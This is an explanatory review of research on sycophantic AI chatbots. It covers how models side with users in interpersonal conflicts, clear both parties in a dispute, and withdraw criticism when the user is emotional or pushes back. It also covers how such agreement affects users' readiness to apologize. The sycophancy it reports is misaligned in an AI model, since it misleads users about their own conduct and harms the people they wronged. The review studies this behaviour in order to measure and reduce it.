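On the advice questions, AI models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues list a rate for each model, ranging from 77 to 94 percent and averaging 87 percent, compared with 39 percent for people. The published paper's headline figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, but this is a gap in percentage points (given as 49 in the abstract and 48 in the results). The headline makes the difference sound smaller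 than it was, because a reader who took the figure as a ratio would put the models' rate at about 58 percent.

However, the percentages for the advice questions and the harmful acts cover only replies that took a clear side. GPT-4o sorted the replies into explicit endorsement, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement and neutral. Human checkers often disagreed about which replies were implicit endorsements and which were neutral, so the researchers left both kinds out of their main results. For the harmful acts, this removed 64 to 92 percent of replies, depending on the model. GPT-5 took a clear side on only 502 of the 6,421 harmful acts, and it endorsed 57 percent of those 502. Explicit endorsements made up about 4 percent of all its replies on harmful acts, and the average across the eleven models was about 10 percent.

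The results therefore don't show that models approve of nearly half of all harmful acts. But the 10 percent figure is probably too low, because it leaves out replies that simply help the user carry out the act. The comparison with people is more reliable. Across all replies to the advice questions, models explicitly endorsed the user about 25 percent of the time, and people did so about 12 percent of the time.

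Another weakness of the single sentences is that many don't describe a wrong to anyone else. About 12 percent concern self-harm, and others concern drinking or wasting money. A sentence taken out of its story also doesn't show why the person acted.

The Reddit posts match Robin's case better because each describes a quarrel. The models could answer only "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole"), so there were no neutral replies to exclude. On average, they cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases. When the researchers let the models answer freely and again counted only clear stances, the average was 56 percent. In an earlier test of eight models, Cheng and colleagues found an average of 42 percent, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 percent.

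### How far to trust Reddit's verdicts

These figures depend on Reddit being right about who was in the wrong, and on the top comment fairly summarizing the forum's view. A randomly chosen member would sometimes have cleared the poster too, so the human rate of 0 percent is artificially low. The 51 percent measures how often the models disagreed with the top comment, but not how much more lenient they are than an ordinary person.

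Reddit's users also tend to be Western and English-speaking, and many of the disputes are about manners. In one, a new mother complains that a delivery driver left food at the door without knocking, although her sign asked people not to knock. Readers elsewhere might judge some of these cases differently. But Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used judgements from paid online workers as the baseline, so it doesn't depend only on Reddit users' judgements.

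Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. A model might clear a poster to please the user, but it might also just apply different moral standards from Reddit's. They showed seven models 200 of the forum's posts as if a stranger had written them, so there was no user to please. The models still varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed the poster in 94 percent of cases and a small Qwen model in only 58 percent. A model that is lenient towards everybody can still strengthen Robin's excuses, but it isn't being sycophantic, and training it to flatter less might not help.

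The forum's commenters are strangers who will never meet the poster. Without the chatbot, Robin would have talked to a friend, and friends are probably more lenient than strangers. None of these studies measured how often friends side with someone who did wrong.

Reddit's verdicts are good enough to show that models often clear people whom many readers would blame, but they are less useful for measuring exactly how often models do so or explaining why.

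### Clearing both sides

Cheng and colleagues tested models in a way that doesn't depend on deciding who was right in a quarrel. They took posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and paired each with a version told from the other person's point of view. A model saw the two versions separately and had to say whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of cases.

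If Robin and Sam both wrote to such a model, each could come to work the next morning believing that an impartial adviser had taken their side.

A model that clears both people in a dispute is not always mistaken. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give the example of a 15-year-old who got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed" night out with coworkers. A model cleared them both, and perhaps neither did anything very wrong, but the test didn't allow that answer. The two accounts also stress different things, so a model can judge each account fairly and still reach contradictory verdicts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by writing both sides' accounts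 from one agreed set of facts for each of 60 invented disputes.

Klem and Peters also repeated the both-sides test on newer models and found that the results depended on how they accessed the model. Researchers usually use an API, which lets a program send questions to a model directly. Most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions that users don't see. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82 percent of quarrels through the API but in only 43 percent through the public website. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. In a separate set of posts whose authors the forum had blamed, it also accepted the poster's framing 30 points more often on the website.

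The design can't show which feature of the websites caused these differences. But Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 percent of which tested models mainly through APIs. Most published rates may therefore be too high or too low for someone like Robin, who would use the app.

### The same post from a stranger and from the user

Li and colleagues also used their 200 posts to compare each model's replies to the same post under two framings. They first asked for the model's opinion of the post as a stranger's, then sent it again as though the user had written it. The first reply served as the baseline for the second.

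In one example, a juror recognizes the defendant as a bully from college. The juror keeps quiet about it, pushes the other jurors to convict, and is pleased when the defendant gets 18 years. When asked about the story's "narrator", a model called the behavior highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the user told the story as their own, the model was much gentler and raised only procedural concerns. It objected even less when it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad.

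Across the 200 posts, the models dropped between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements when the user told the story as their own rather than a stranger's. They rarely changed in the other direction. GPT-5 dropped 40.6 percent of its critical judgements but became critical in only 3.5 percent of the cases where it had cleared the stranger, and Claude never did so. If the models were simply inconsistent, we would expect a more even split between the two directions.

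Li and colleagues counted a reply as critical only if it implied that the user had acted wrongly, so a reply that said nothing about fault counted as not critical. When criticism "vanished", some users got approval, while others got a reply that didn't mention fault.

The researchers then told the models how the user had been feeling, either in a background note or in an earlier message from the user. With the background note, the share of critical judgements that disappeared rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points for lonely users and 10.3 points for distressed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude changed little in response to a background note, but the share of its criticisms that disappeared rose by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed.

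Li and colleagues suggest that models treat emotions as a sign of vulnerability and hold back criticism from the people who may need it most. This fits the results for loneliness, but joy also increased the effect, by 7.8 points. Perhaps any mention of feelings makes the conversation more personal, and bad feelings increase the effect further.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. When users had negative feelings, models that had disagreed with an opinion tended to avoid taking a stance on it rather than agree. The researchers call this *evasive sycophancy*. The effect was very large for GPT-4o with angry users, although GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. Evasive replies would be easy to miss because they can sound balanced. If Robin writes while still upset, the most likely failure may be a sympathetic reply that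 never discusses Sam.

A user's job, like their feelings, can change a model's verdict. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, had simulated users talk neutrally about their jobs before asking how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points across twenty professions. But the changes didn't consistently favor the user. For example, GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss. The model seems to have adapted to what someone in that job might think rather than excusing the user.

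### How the user tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that small choices in how users tell a story can also matter. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted on r/AmITheAsshole in early 2025 and used one model to rewrite them in eleven ways, keeping the basic conflict the same. Four other models then judged the originals and the rewrites, and could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

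Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts. This is about what we would expect by chance, since the models gave different answers to the same text 4 to 13 percent of the time. Changes in viewpoint altered 24.3 percent. These edits either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person but removed the forum's special language.

When the narrator became a third person, the models overall moved away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither, rather than simply becoming harsher. This is better evidence that their verdicts are unstable than that they favor whoever is speaking. That instability is still a problem for anyone who treats the first answer as a ruling, especially in unclear cases. Across all the edits, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that only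 the other person was at fault.

The researchers also added sentences that could sway the verdict. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the narrator alone, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots believe whatever users tell them. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers changed the man's closing question about whether he was in the wrong to a statement that he wasn't, three of the four blamed him.

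An effect of 1.9 points is small, and in the tea case the edit also removed the man's self-doubt, so the missing doubt may have counted against him. Other excuses worked better, and the most effective at shifting blame away from the narrator was adding that the other person had "done this kind of thing before". If this carries over to Robin, insisting on having done nothing wrong would achieve little, but mentioning that Sam is always late might work. The model cannot check Sam's record, and Robin may sincerely believe the claim.

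The models' verdicts changed most when the researchers changed how they asked for them. In a balanced sample of 1,200 texts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases when they had to choose a verdict and then explain it, but in 9.2 percent when they were given only the dilemma. About a fifth of these replies contained no verdict, and many others offered support and practical advice. Across all the changes in how the researchers asked, the models switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them 1,715 times, and from clearing to blaming 395 times.

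Li and colleagues asked models to comment on a stranger's behavior, but sent the user's own post without any such request. Models may have criticized users less than strangers partly because they weren't asked to judge them. The findings about emotions don't have this problem, because the models got the user's post without instructions whether or not the user's mood was included.

So people in Robin's position may get a more critical answer if they clearly ask for a verdict, but not necessarily a more accurate one. When the models had to give their explanation before their verdict, 22.8 percent of the verdicts on the unedited dilemmas changed, though the facts were the same.

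Reasoning at length before answering may make a model less partial, but it doesn't clearly make its verdicts dependable. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang that audited the both-sides test, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was less likely to clear both people. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, 19.4 percent of the models' verdicts still changed when the question was asked differently.

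### Real conversations with Claude

People talking to a chatbot, unlike those posting on a forum, may hint at what they did or argue with the answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is based on a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026. After removing repeat users, the researchers found about 38,000 conversations in which users asked for advice on what to do in their own lives.

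A Claude model graded the replies for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. By this measure, 9 percent of the guidance conversations were sycophantic. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so they would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

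The 9 percent isn't directly comparable to the 51 percent from Reddit because the two studies counted different kinds of cases. Cheng and colleagues chose only cases in which the forum had blamed the poster. Anthropic counted everyone who asked for guidance, including people asking about job offers or medication, and most of them probably hadn't wronged anyone. Even the relationship figure includes some cases that don't involve wrongdoing, such as when Claude helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic's study doesn't report how often Claude sided with users who had behaved badly.

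Anthropic's study reports that Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, after hearing only the user's side. The model that graded the conversations was also a Claude model and also saw only the user's side, so it might miss some of the same things. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of its grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

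Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, at 18 percent compared with 9 percent. Users pushed back most often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations, against an average of 15 percent in other areas. Some of this difference may come from how sycophancy was measured. The grader checked, among other things, whether Claude kept to its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail at this if someone challenges it. People may also push back more in emotional or unclear cases, where a good answer is already harder to give. In Robin's case, the chatbot might ask whether Sam was really to blame, then apologize for its doubt after Robin gives six more examples of Sam being late.

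### Why models take the user's side

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with training. Developers typically have people compare or rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one of several papers to link sycophancy to this process, suggests that raters may favor replies that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings would learn to agree more, even if nobody intended this.

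Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done. The researchers also found that collections of human preferences developers use for training rewarded socially sycophantic replies.

The best-known case of such training going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed, but it shows that a developer can accidentally make a widely used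 model much more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the update can't explain their results.

A one-sided account makes the problem worse, because the model has no other account to compare it with. *DLawBench* (2026), a set of tests in which models advise simulated legal clients, shows how models can side with a user without flattery. The models often started from the client's version of events and used real legal knowledge to build a case on it. The advice looked professional but rested on unchecked claims. A chatbot could likewise assume that Sam's figures really were late and use everyday ideas about fairness at work to build a case for Robin.

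The Reddit commenters also had only the poster's side, yet they blamed people whom the models cleared, so one-sided stories can't fully explain the models' leniency. Perhaps people are quicker to wonder what a story leaves out, or perhaps they have less reason to be nice.

The explanations also overlap. Anthropic suggests that it is harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user pushes back because its training encourages helpfulness and empathy, and because it has only one side of the story. If that is right, a developer could keep the model's empathy and train it specifically on how to respond to pushback.

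### Retraining and newer models

Anthropic's researchers identified the ways users push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each situation, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

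The researchers tested each new model on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The model had to continue each conversation as though the earlier replies were its own. This makes sycophancy harder to avoid, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics.

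Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the drop, since a lot else changes between models. The test may also favor new models somewhat, because the researchers built it from conversations that older models had handled badly. And because the test was deliberately difficult, the result doesn't show that the rate also halved in everyday use. Still, it suggests that sycophancy about relationships isn't a fixed feature of chatbots.

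Other evidence on recent models is mixed. Isley and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were no more lenient when the poster told the story than when a neutral narrator did, as long as nobody had instructed them to be more receptive. These results look much better than Li and colleagues' results with older models, although the two studies asked for judgements in different ways.

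The result doesn't show that the model's judgements were right, because a model could also treat both versions alike by being equally lenient towards everyone. Other models from 2026 still have the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both people in more than 40% of quarrels even on its public website, where it did better.

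## What agreement from an AI does to a user's sense of responsibility

A model can side with Robin without changing Robin's mind. Robin might shrug the reply off, or might have felt blameless already. So the finding that models often clear users whom other people blame is only one part of the argument that AI amplifies self-serving moral reasoning. The full argument has four premises:

1. People who have wronged someone take the conflict to an AI.
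2. The AI sides with them more than the people they would otherwise have asked.
3. When the AI sides with them, they become less ready to take responsibility.
4. The change lasts, and it alters what they do.

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Who takes a conflict to an AI

Many people ask AI about their personal lives. Cheng and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and another in which nearly half of single adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, give lower figures for using chatbots as personal support, at 12 percent of US teenagers and over 20 percent of young adults.

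None of these figures shows how many people had wronged someone. Everyday quarrels are common. When Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for an experiment, just under half could recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. But the researchers paid them to discuss it with an AI, and people who do this unprompted may have more doubts about what they did or want more reassurance.

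### Whether people would have been tougher

The main evidence that AI is more lenient than people comes from comparing models with strangers on Reddit and with advice columnists. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned this comparison in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*. Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture real social life, where people are also "likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

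In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on what people expect from an AI. Users may want an adviser, an editor or a neutral outside opinion, often all from the same system, so no single human baseline fits. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as neutral and objective. They agree that people closer to the user might answer differently, but leave open whether the gap between the AI's answers and people's would then be larger or smaller.

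This is a good defense of the claim that AI is less impartial than it seems, but whether Robin is worse off for having asked an AI depends on whom Robin would have asked instead. Even a lenient friend might know Sam and have to live with the consequences of bad advice. If Robin would have talked to nobody, Robin might have judged the matter alone that evening more forgivingly than any adviser would, or much more harshly.

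### Three experiments on agreement

The best-known evidence that agreement from an AI makes people less ready to take responsibility comes from three experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The 2,405 participants were all fluent English speakers in the United States, and their average age was 38.

In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. The forum's top comment on each post had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o's response had cleared the writer. In one post, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. He then tells his siblings, and the news reaches his sister-in-law. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother, in front of the family, that her aunt "actually raised" her.

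Each participant then read one reply. Half read an agreeing reply, which was GPT-4o's own answer, and half read a disapproving one, which GPT-4o had rewritten to follow the arguments of the human comment. The agreeing reply about the pregnancy praised the husband's caution and told him not to feel guilty. The disapproving reply called his behavior poorly thought out and suggested that such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. In Study 2a the replies also varied in tone, and some sounded like a close friend while others sounded more like a machine. In Study 2b the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others, falsely, that a person had.

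In Study 3, participants described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o, which gave eight replies. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an action, such as apologizing, unless the participant asked about it. Any difference between the groups therefore came mostly from the AI's judgement of the participant.

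All three experiments used the same main measures, on seven-point scales. Participants rated how right or wrong their behavior had been. They also rated three statements: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again. The researchers averaged these three ratings into one score for willingness to *repair*.

The table shows how people who got agreement differed from people who got disapproval.

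| Experiment | Participants | What they responded to | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2a | 804 | One reply about an imagined dilemma, in a warm or machine-like tone | 2.04 points higher (62 percent) | 1.45 points lower (28 percent) |
| Study 2b | 801 | One reply about an imagined dilemma, labelled as human or AI | 1.53 points higher (43 percent) | 1.03 points lower (21 percent) |
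| Study 3 | 800 | A live chat about their own conflict | 1.04 points higher (25 percent) | 0.49 points lower (10 percent) |

The percentages are harder to interpret than the points because they compare averages on a scale that starts at one. For the live chats, they imply that people rated themselves at about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after agreement, where 4 is the middle of the scale. Willingness to repair was roughly 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after agreement. After eight replies from an AI that agreed with them, people were on average still slightly inclined to put things right, so the typical participant didn't go from remorse to defiance.

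The effects were clearly smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. People know a lot about their own quarrels that no reply can change, whereas participants who had just read a stranger's story had little besides the reply to judge by. The procedure may have added to the difference. In the imagined dilemmas, participants were told to write the other person a message explaining why they were in the right or in the wrong before they rated themselves. Mulder and van Dijk's experiments suggest that arguing for one side can itself affect how people feel about a wrong, so some of the effect in Studies 2a and 2b may come from writing the message rather than directly from the reply.

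In the paper's most striking result, 75 percent of those letters contained an apology or an admission of fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50 percent after agreeing replies. Cheng and colleagues describe the letter-writing task only for the imagined dilemmas; participants in the live chats wrote down their impressions of the AI instead. The letter writers hadn't committed the acts in question and their recipients didn't exist, so the task made it easy to repeat the verdict they had just read. Even so, half of those who had read that they were in the right apologized or admitted fault.

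### Tone, labels and warnings

A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates don't rule out a modest effect, but tone clearly mattered much less than whether the reply was approving or disapproving. The warm replies, including the disapproving ones, opened with "Hey there" and were worded as a friend would speak. The experiment didn't test whether acknowledging somebody's feelings makes them more likely to excuse themselves.

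Telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't protect them either. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought it came from an AI, but agreement affected their judgements about as much as when they thought it came from a person. Robin could be quite sceptical of chatbots and still feel better about having blamed Sam after one agreed.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a test of stronger labels. The researchers recruited 2,800 people and had those who had been in a dispute talk to an agreeing AI. Some saw no label, some saw a reminder that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic, which in one version also described the harm this can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. A general warning may be hard to apply.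 Even if Robin knows that chatbots flatter people, Robin still has to work out whether this reply about Sam is flattery.

In Study 2b, agreement had a larger effect on participants who saw the AI as more objective. But they formed that impression after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had convinced them. Participants didn't need the AI to challenge them to think it was fair. When they wrote about their impressions, 7 percent of those who got agreement described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who got disapproval.

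Cheng and colleagues also checked whether age, personality, experience with AI and other traits explained the results, and found that agreement remained the main influence. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The results suggest that the problem isn't confined to a vulnerable group, but an average effect doesn't show that everybody is affected. Independent experts have asked for broader samples. One of them, the computer scientist Mikel Galar, calls the evidence solid in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, but wants to see whether it holds for other kinds of people and other uses.

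### Whether agreement or disapproval caused the gap

A more serious limit is that the experiments compared an AI that took people's side with one that took the other side, without a control group that used a neutral AI or no AI. In the live chats, people also rated themselves only after the conversation, so we don't know how they would have rated themselves before it.

People scored 4.4 on willingness to repair after talking to the agreeing AI and 4.9 after talking to the disapproving AI. How much each AI contributed to this gap depends on what people who had talked to nobody would have scored. A score of 4.9 would mean that only the agreeing AI had an effect, by lowering willingness, while 4.4 would mean that only the disapproving AI did, by raising it. Any score in between would mean that both contributed. The score could also fall outside this range, since talking a quarrel through might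 make people more willing to repair it whichever side the AI takes.

Showing that an agreeable chatbot strengthens people's excuses requires comparing it with no conversation at all. If the whole difference between agreeable and disapproving chatbots came from disapproval weakening excuses, agreeable chatbots would be missing a chance to help people, but they wouldn't be making anyone's excuses worse.

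The disapproving AI was not always honest either. In the live chats, it was instructed to consider participants in the wrong whatever they had done. The researchers had asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, so some participants may have had little to apologize for, and the disapproving AI could have been the one that distorted their judgement. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the alternatives to the sycophantic models as ones that "gave it to them straight", which is fair for the replies to the imagined dilemmas, since those followed the forum's verdict, but not for the live chats.

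Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, explaining that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. This is a real difficulty that calls for care in interpreting a neutral group, but it doesn't justify leaving one out. It also wouldn't affect a comparison with people who had no conversation, or with how participants said they felt before the chat.

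The comparison is still useful for choosing between chatbots. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the experiment and had them write the next reply. Without special instructions, both models endorsed participants' actions at rates much closer to the agreeing AI's than to the disapproving AI's. People who use such models are therefore probably less ready to make amends than they would be if the models criticized them. This conclusion is tentative, partly because ordinary chatbots can suggest an apology without being asked, which the experimental versions could not do.

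Ibrahim and colleagues have since compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one to separate the effect of active agreement from the absence of challenge. For the neutral AI, a model wrote each reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, which they report only briefly, participants responded to conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

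This result counts somewhat against the idea that agreement alone explains Cheng and colleagues' findings. Blaming the victim is one of Bandura's mechanisms, so we might expect more of it when an AI keeps taking the user's side. But the two studies measured different things. Robin could feel more in the right, and less inclined to apologize, without thinking worse of Sam. If people also take neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, a neutral AI may have some of the same effect as an agreeing one.

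A study of opinions also suggests that disagreement has its own effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed statements with an ordinary AI, one of two sycophantic versions, or one designed to be objective. Compared with the ordinary AI, the objective one moved people towards disagreeing with the statement. People also lost confidence in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective AI, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. Guilt may respond differently from opinions, since people may defend their own conduct harder than their views on a topic. Still, the disapproving AI probably contributed something to the gap in the live chats.

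On present evidence, the side an AI takes affects how responsible people feel. Agreement plausibly makes them feel less responsible than they would have without an AI, but this is unproven.

### Why people go back

Any effect an AI's agreement has in one chat could be repeated if the user comes back for more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the agreeing AI more than the disapproving one. They were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions, in both the live chats and Study 2a. The researchers argue that this gives developers little reason to make their models less agreeable.

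The missing neutral group is a problem here too, because people may simply dislike an AI that condemns them. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by having 500 people try a sycophantic version, a neutral version and one that challenged what they said, in random order. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people weren't especially likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they said more often than people who chose the other versions that it understood them best. People who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

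So only a small majority preferred agreement. The results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* are also a little more encouraging for developers. Participants trusted the ordinary AI most and were most satisfied with it, though its lead over the two sycophantic versions may be small. They rated the objective version as clearly less respectful than the others. Avoiding coldness or constant correction may matter more to people than being flattered.

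### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effects of repeated use. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that used no AI for the study. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, choosing from sixteen topics about acts that may be unwise, such as refusing to help someone, ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Many of these acts involve other people, but not all of them are wrongs.

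The study found little sign that frequent agreement made people think better of themselves over three weeks, which might have been long enough for an effect to appear. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic AI were no less intellectually humble at the end, and they didn't rate themselves more favorably against the average person. They rated themselves slightly higher against specific people in their lives, but this could easily be due to chance. They felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but more certain than people whose AI had challenged them. This fits the suspicion that disapproval accounts for part of the gap in single chats.

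People's feelings about the others around them changed. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. In the neutral group, the gap between the two was about a third of a point wider on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the weeks, even though it had no memory between conversations.

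These effects are small, but they suggest an indirect way for AI to protect an excuse. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then think about raising it with somebody they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. Robin's chatbot might not make Robin's excuses more convincing, but if Robin then decides not to ring a friend who knows Sam, nobody will point out what the excuses leave out.

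The three-week study doesn't show whether this happens to people who have done wrong. Its main outcomes did not include guilt, blame or willingness to repair, so we can't tell from it whether the effects Cheng and colleagues measured grow with repetition or fade after a day.

### Whether a changed judgement lasts

Evidence that a brief chat can change a moral judgement for longer comes from a small study of judgements about other people. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts on a nine-point scale. The acts included a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgement without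 telling them. For the other four, it chatted about unrelated topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant had rated an act above the middle of the scale. The average of these ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 when 47 of the participants rated the acts again about two weeks later. The chatbot argued for strictness when the first rating was below the middle. Among the 26 people with complete results in this group, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed.

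According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings could be due to chance. Regression to the mean could also explain the effect. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, with or without a chatbot, and here the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The comparison acts don't rule this out by themselves, because their average combined high and low ratings and would have stayed much the same anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The study had few participants, so it would be good for another team to try to replicate the result.

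Even if the result holds up, it concerns persuasion rather than agreement. The chatbot argued against what participants had just told it, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports what the user already wants to believe. The effect of agreement might last even longer, because nothing prompts the user to reconsider, or it might wear off as soon as Robin sees Sam looking miserable at the next desk. People may also hold on to a new opinion about a stranger's teacher more easily than a new opinion about something they did themselves. The study also gives a reason to doubt that people who change their judgements will treat others differently. The chatbot had an inconsistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved, and arguing for leniency produced no significant change.

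### From intentions to conduct

Meng's letter credits Cheng and colleagues with linking the way developers train models to "downstream human behavior", but the experiments mostly measured intention. Within minutes of the conversation, participants rated whether they should apologize or make amends, and the researchers didn't follow up to find out who did. A follow-up would have been difficult because the researchers told participants before they left that the AI's judgement was part of the experiment and not a real assessment. Telling them was fair, but it may have undone the effect that a follow-up would have measured.

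People often fail to do what they intend, so a lower intention to apologize may reduce actual apologies by less than the ratings suggest. Someone who scores 4.9 after a critical chat might keep putting off the apology and never make it, while someone who scores 4.4 might apologize the next morning because the other person looks upset. The only evidence on conduct in these experiments comes from the letters, which nobody received.

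A small change in intention could also make a large difference to what someone does. If Robin was already wavering, it might decide whether Robin corrects the story while the manager still remembers it. An average difference of half a point could arise because the chatbot's reply settled the matter for a few people and changed nothing for many others.

No study here tracked what people who had wronged someone did after a conversation with an AI, and none asked the person they had wronged. A user's own report of what they did would not be enough. If Robin says "sorry about all that" in the corridor but never tells the manager about the missed check, Robin may count that as an apology while Sam is still in trouble for sending the figures late.

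## When an excuse is true or does no harm

Robin told the manager that Sam had sent the figures late. Suppose this was true, and Sam had sent them ten minutes before the deadline. A chatbot that persuaded Robin to stop blaming the late figures would make Robin's view of the day less accurate, as a flattering chatbot would in the original story.

A *warranted excuse* is a reason that reduces or removes a person's blame. An AI that treats every excuse as self-serving will reject the warranted ones too. Some criminologists think poor excuses do less harm than people suppose.

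### Justification and excuse

In everyday speech, someone making an "excuse" may be claiming that the act was not wrong in the circumstances, which is a *justification*, or admitting that it was wrong but claiming to be less to blame for it, which is an *excuse* in the strict sense. Kelly points out in *What Is an Excuse?* (2013) that judging an act to be wrong is different from judging the person to be blameworthy. Either kind of excuse can be warranted. Bandura's "moral justification" is different from both because it means presenting a harmful act as worthy, whether or not it is.

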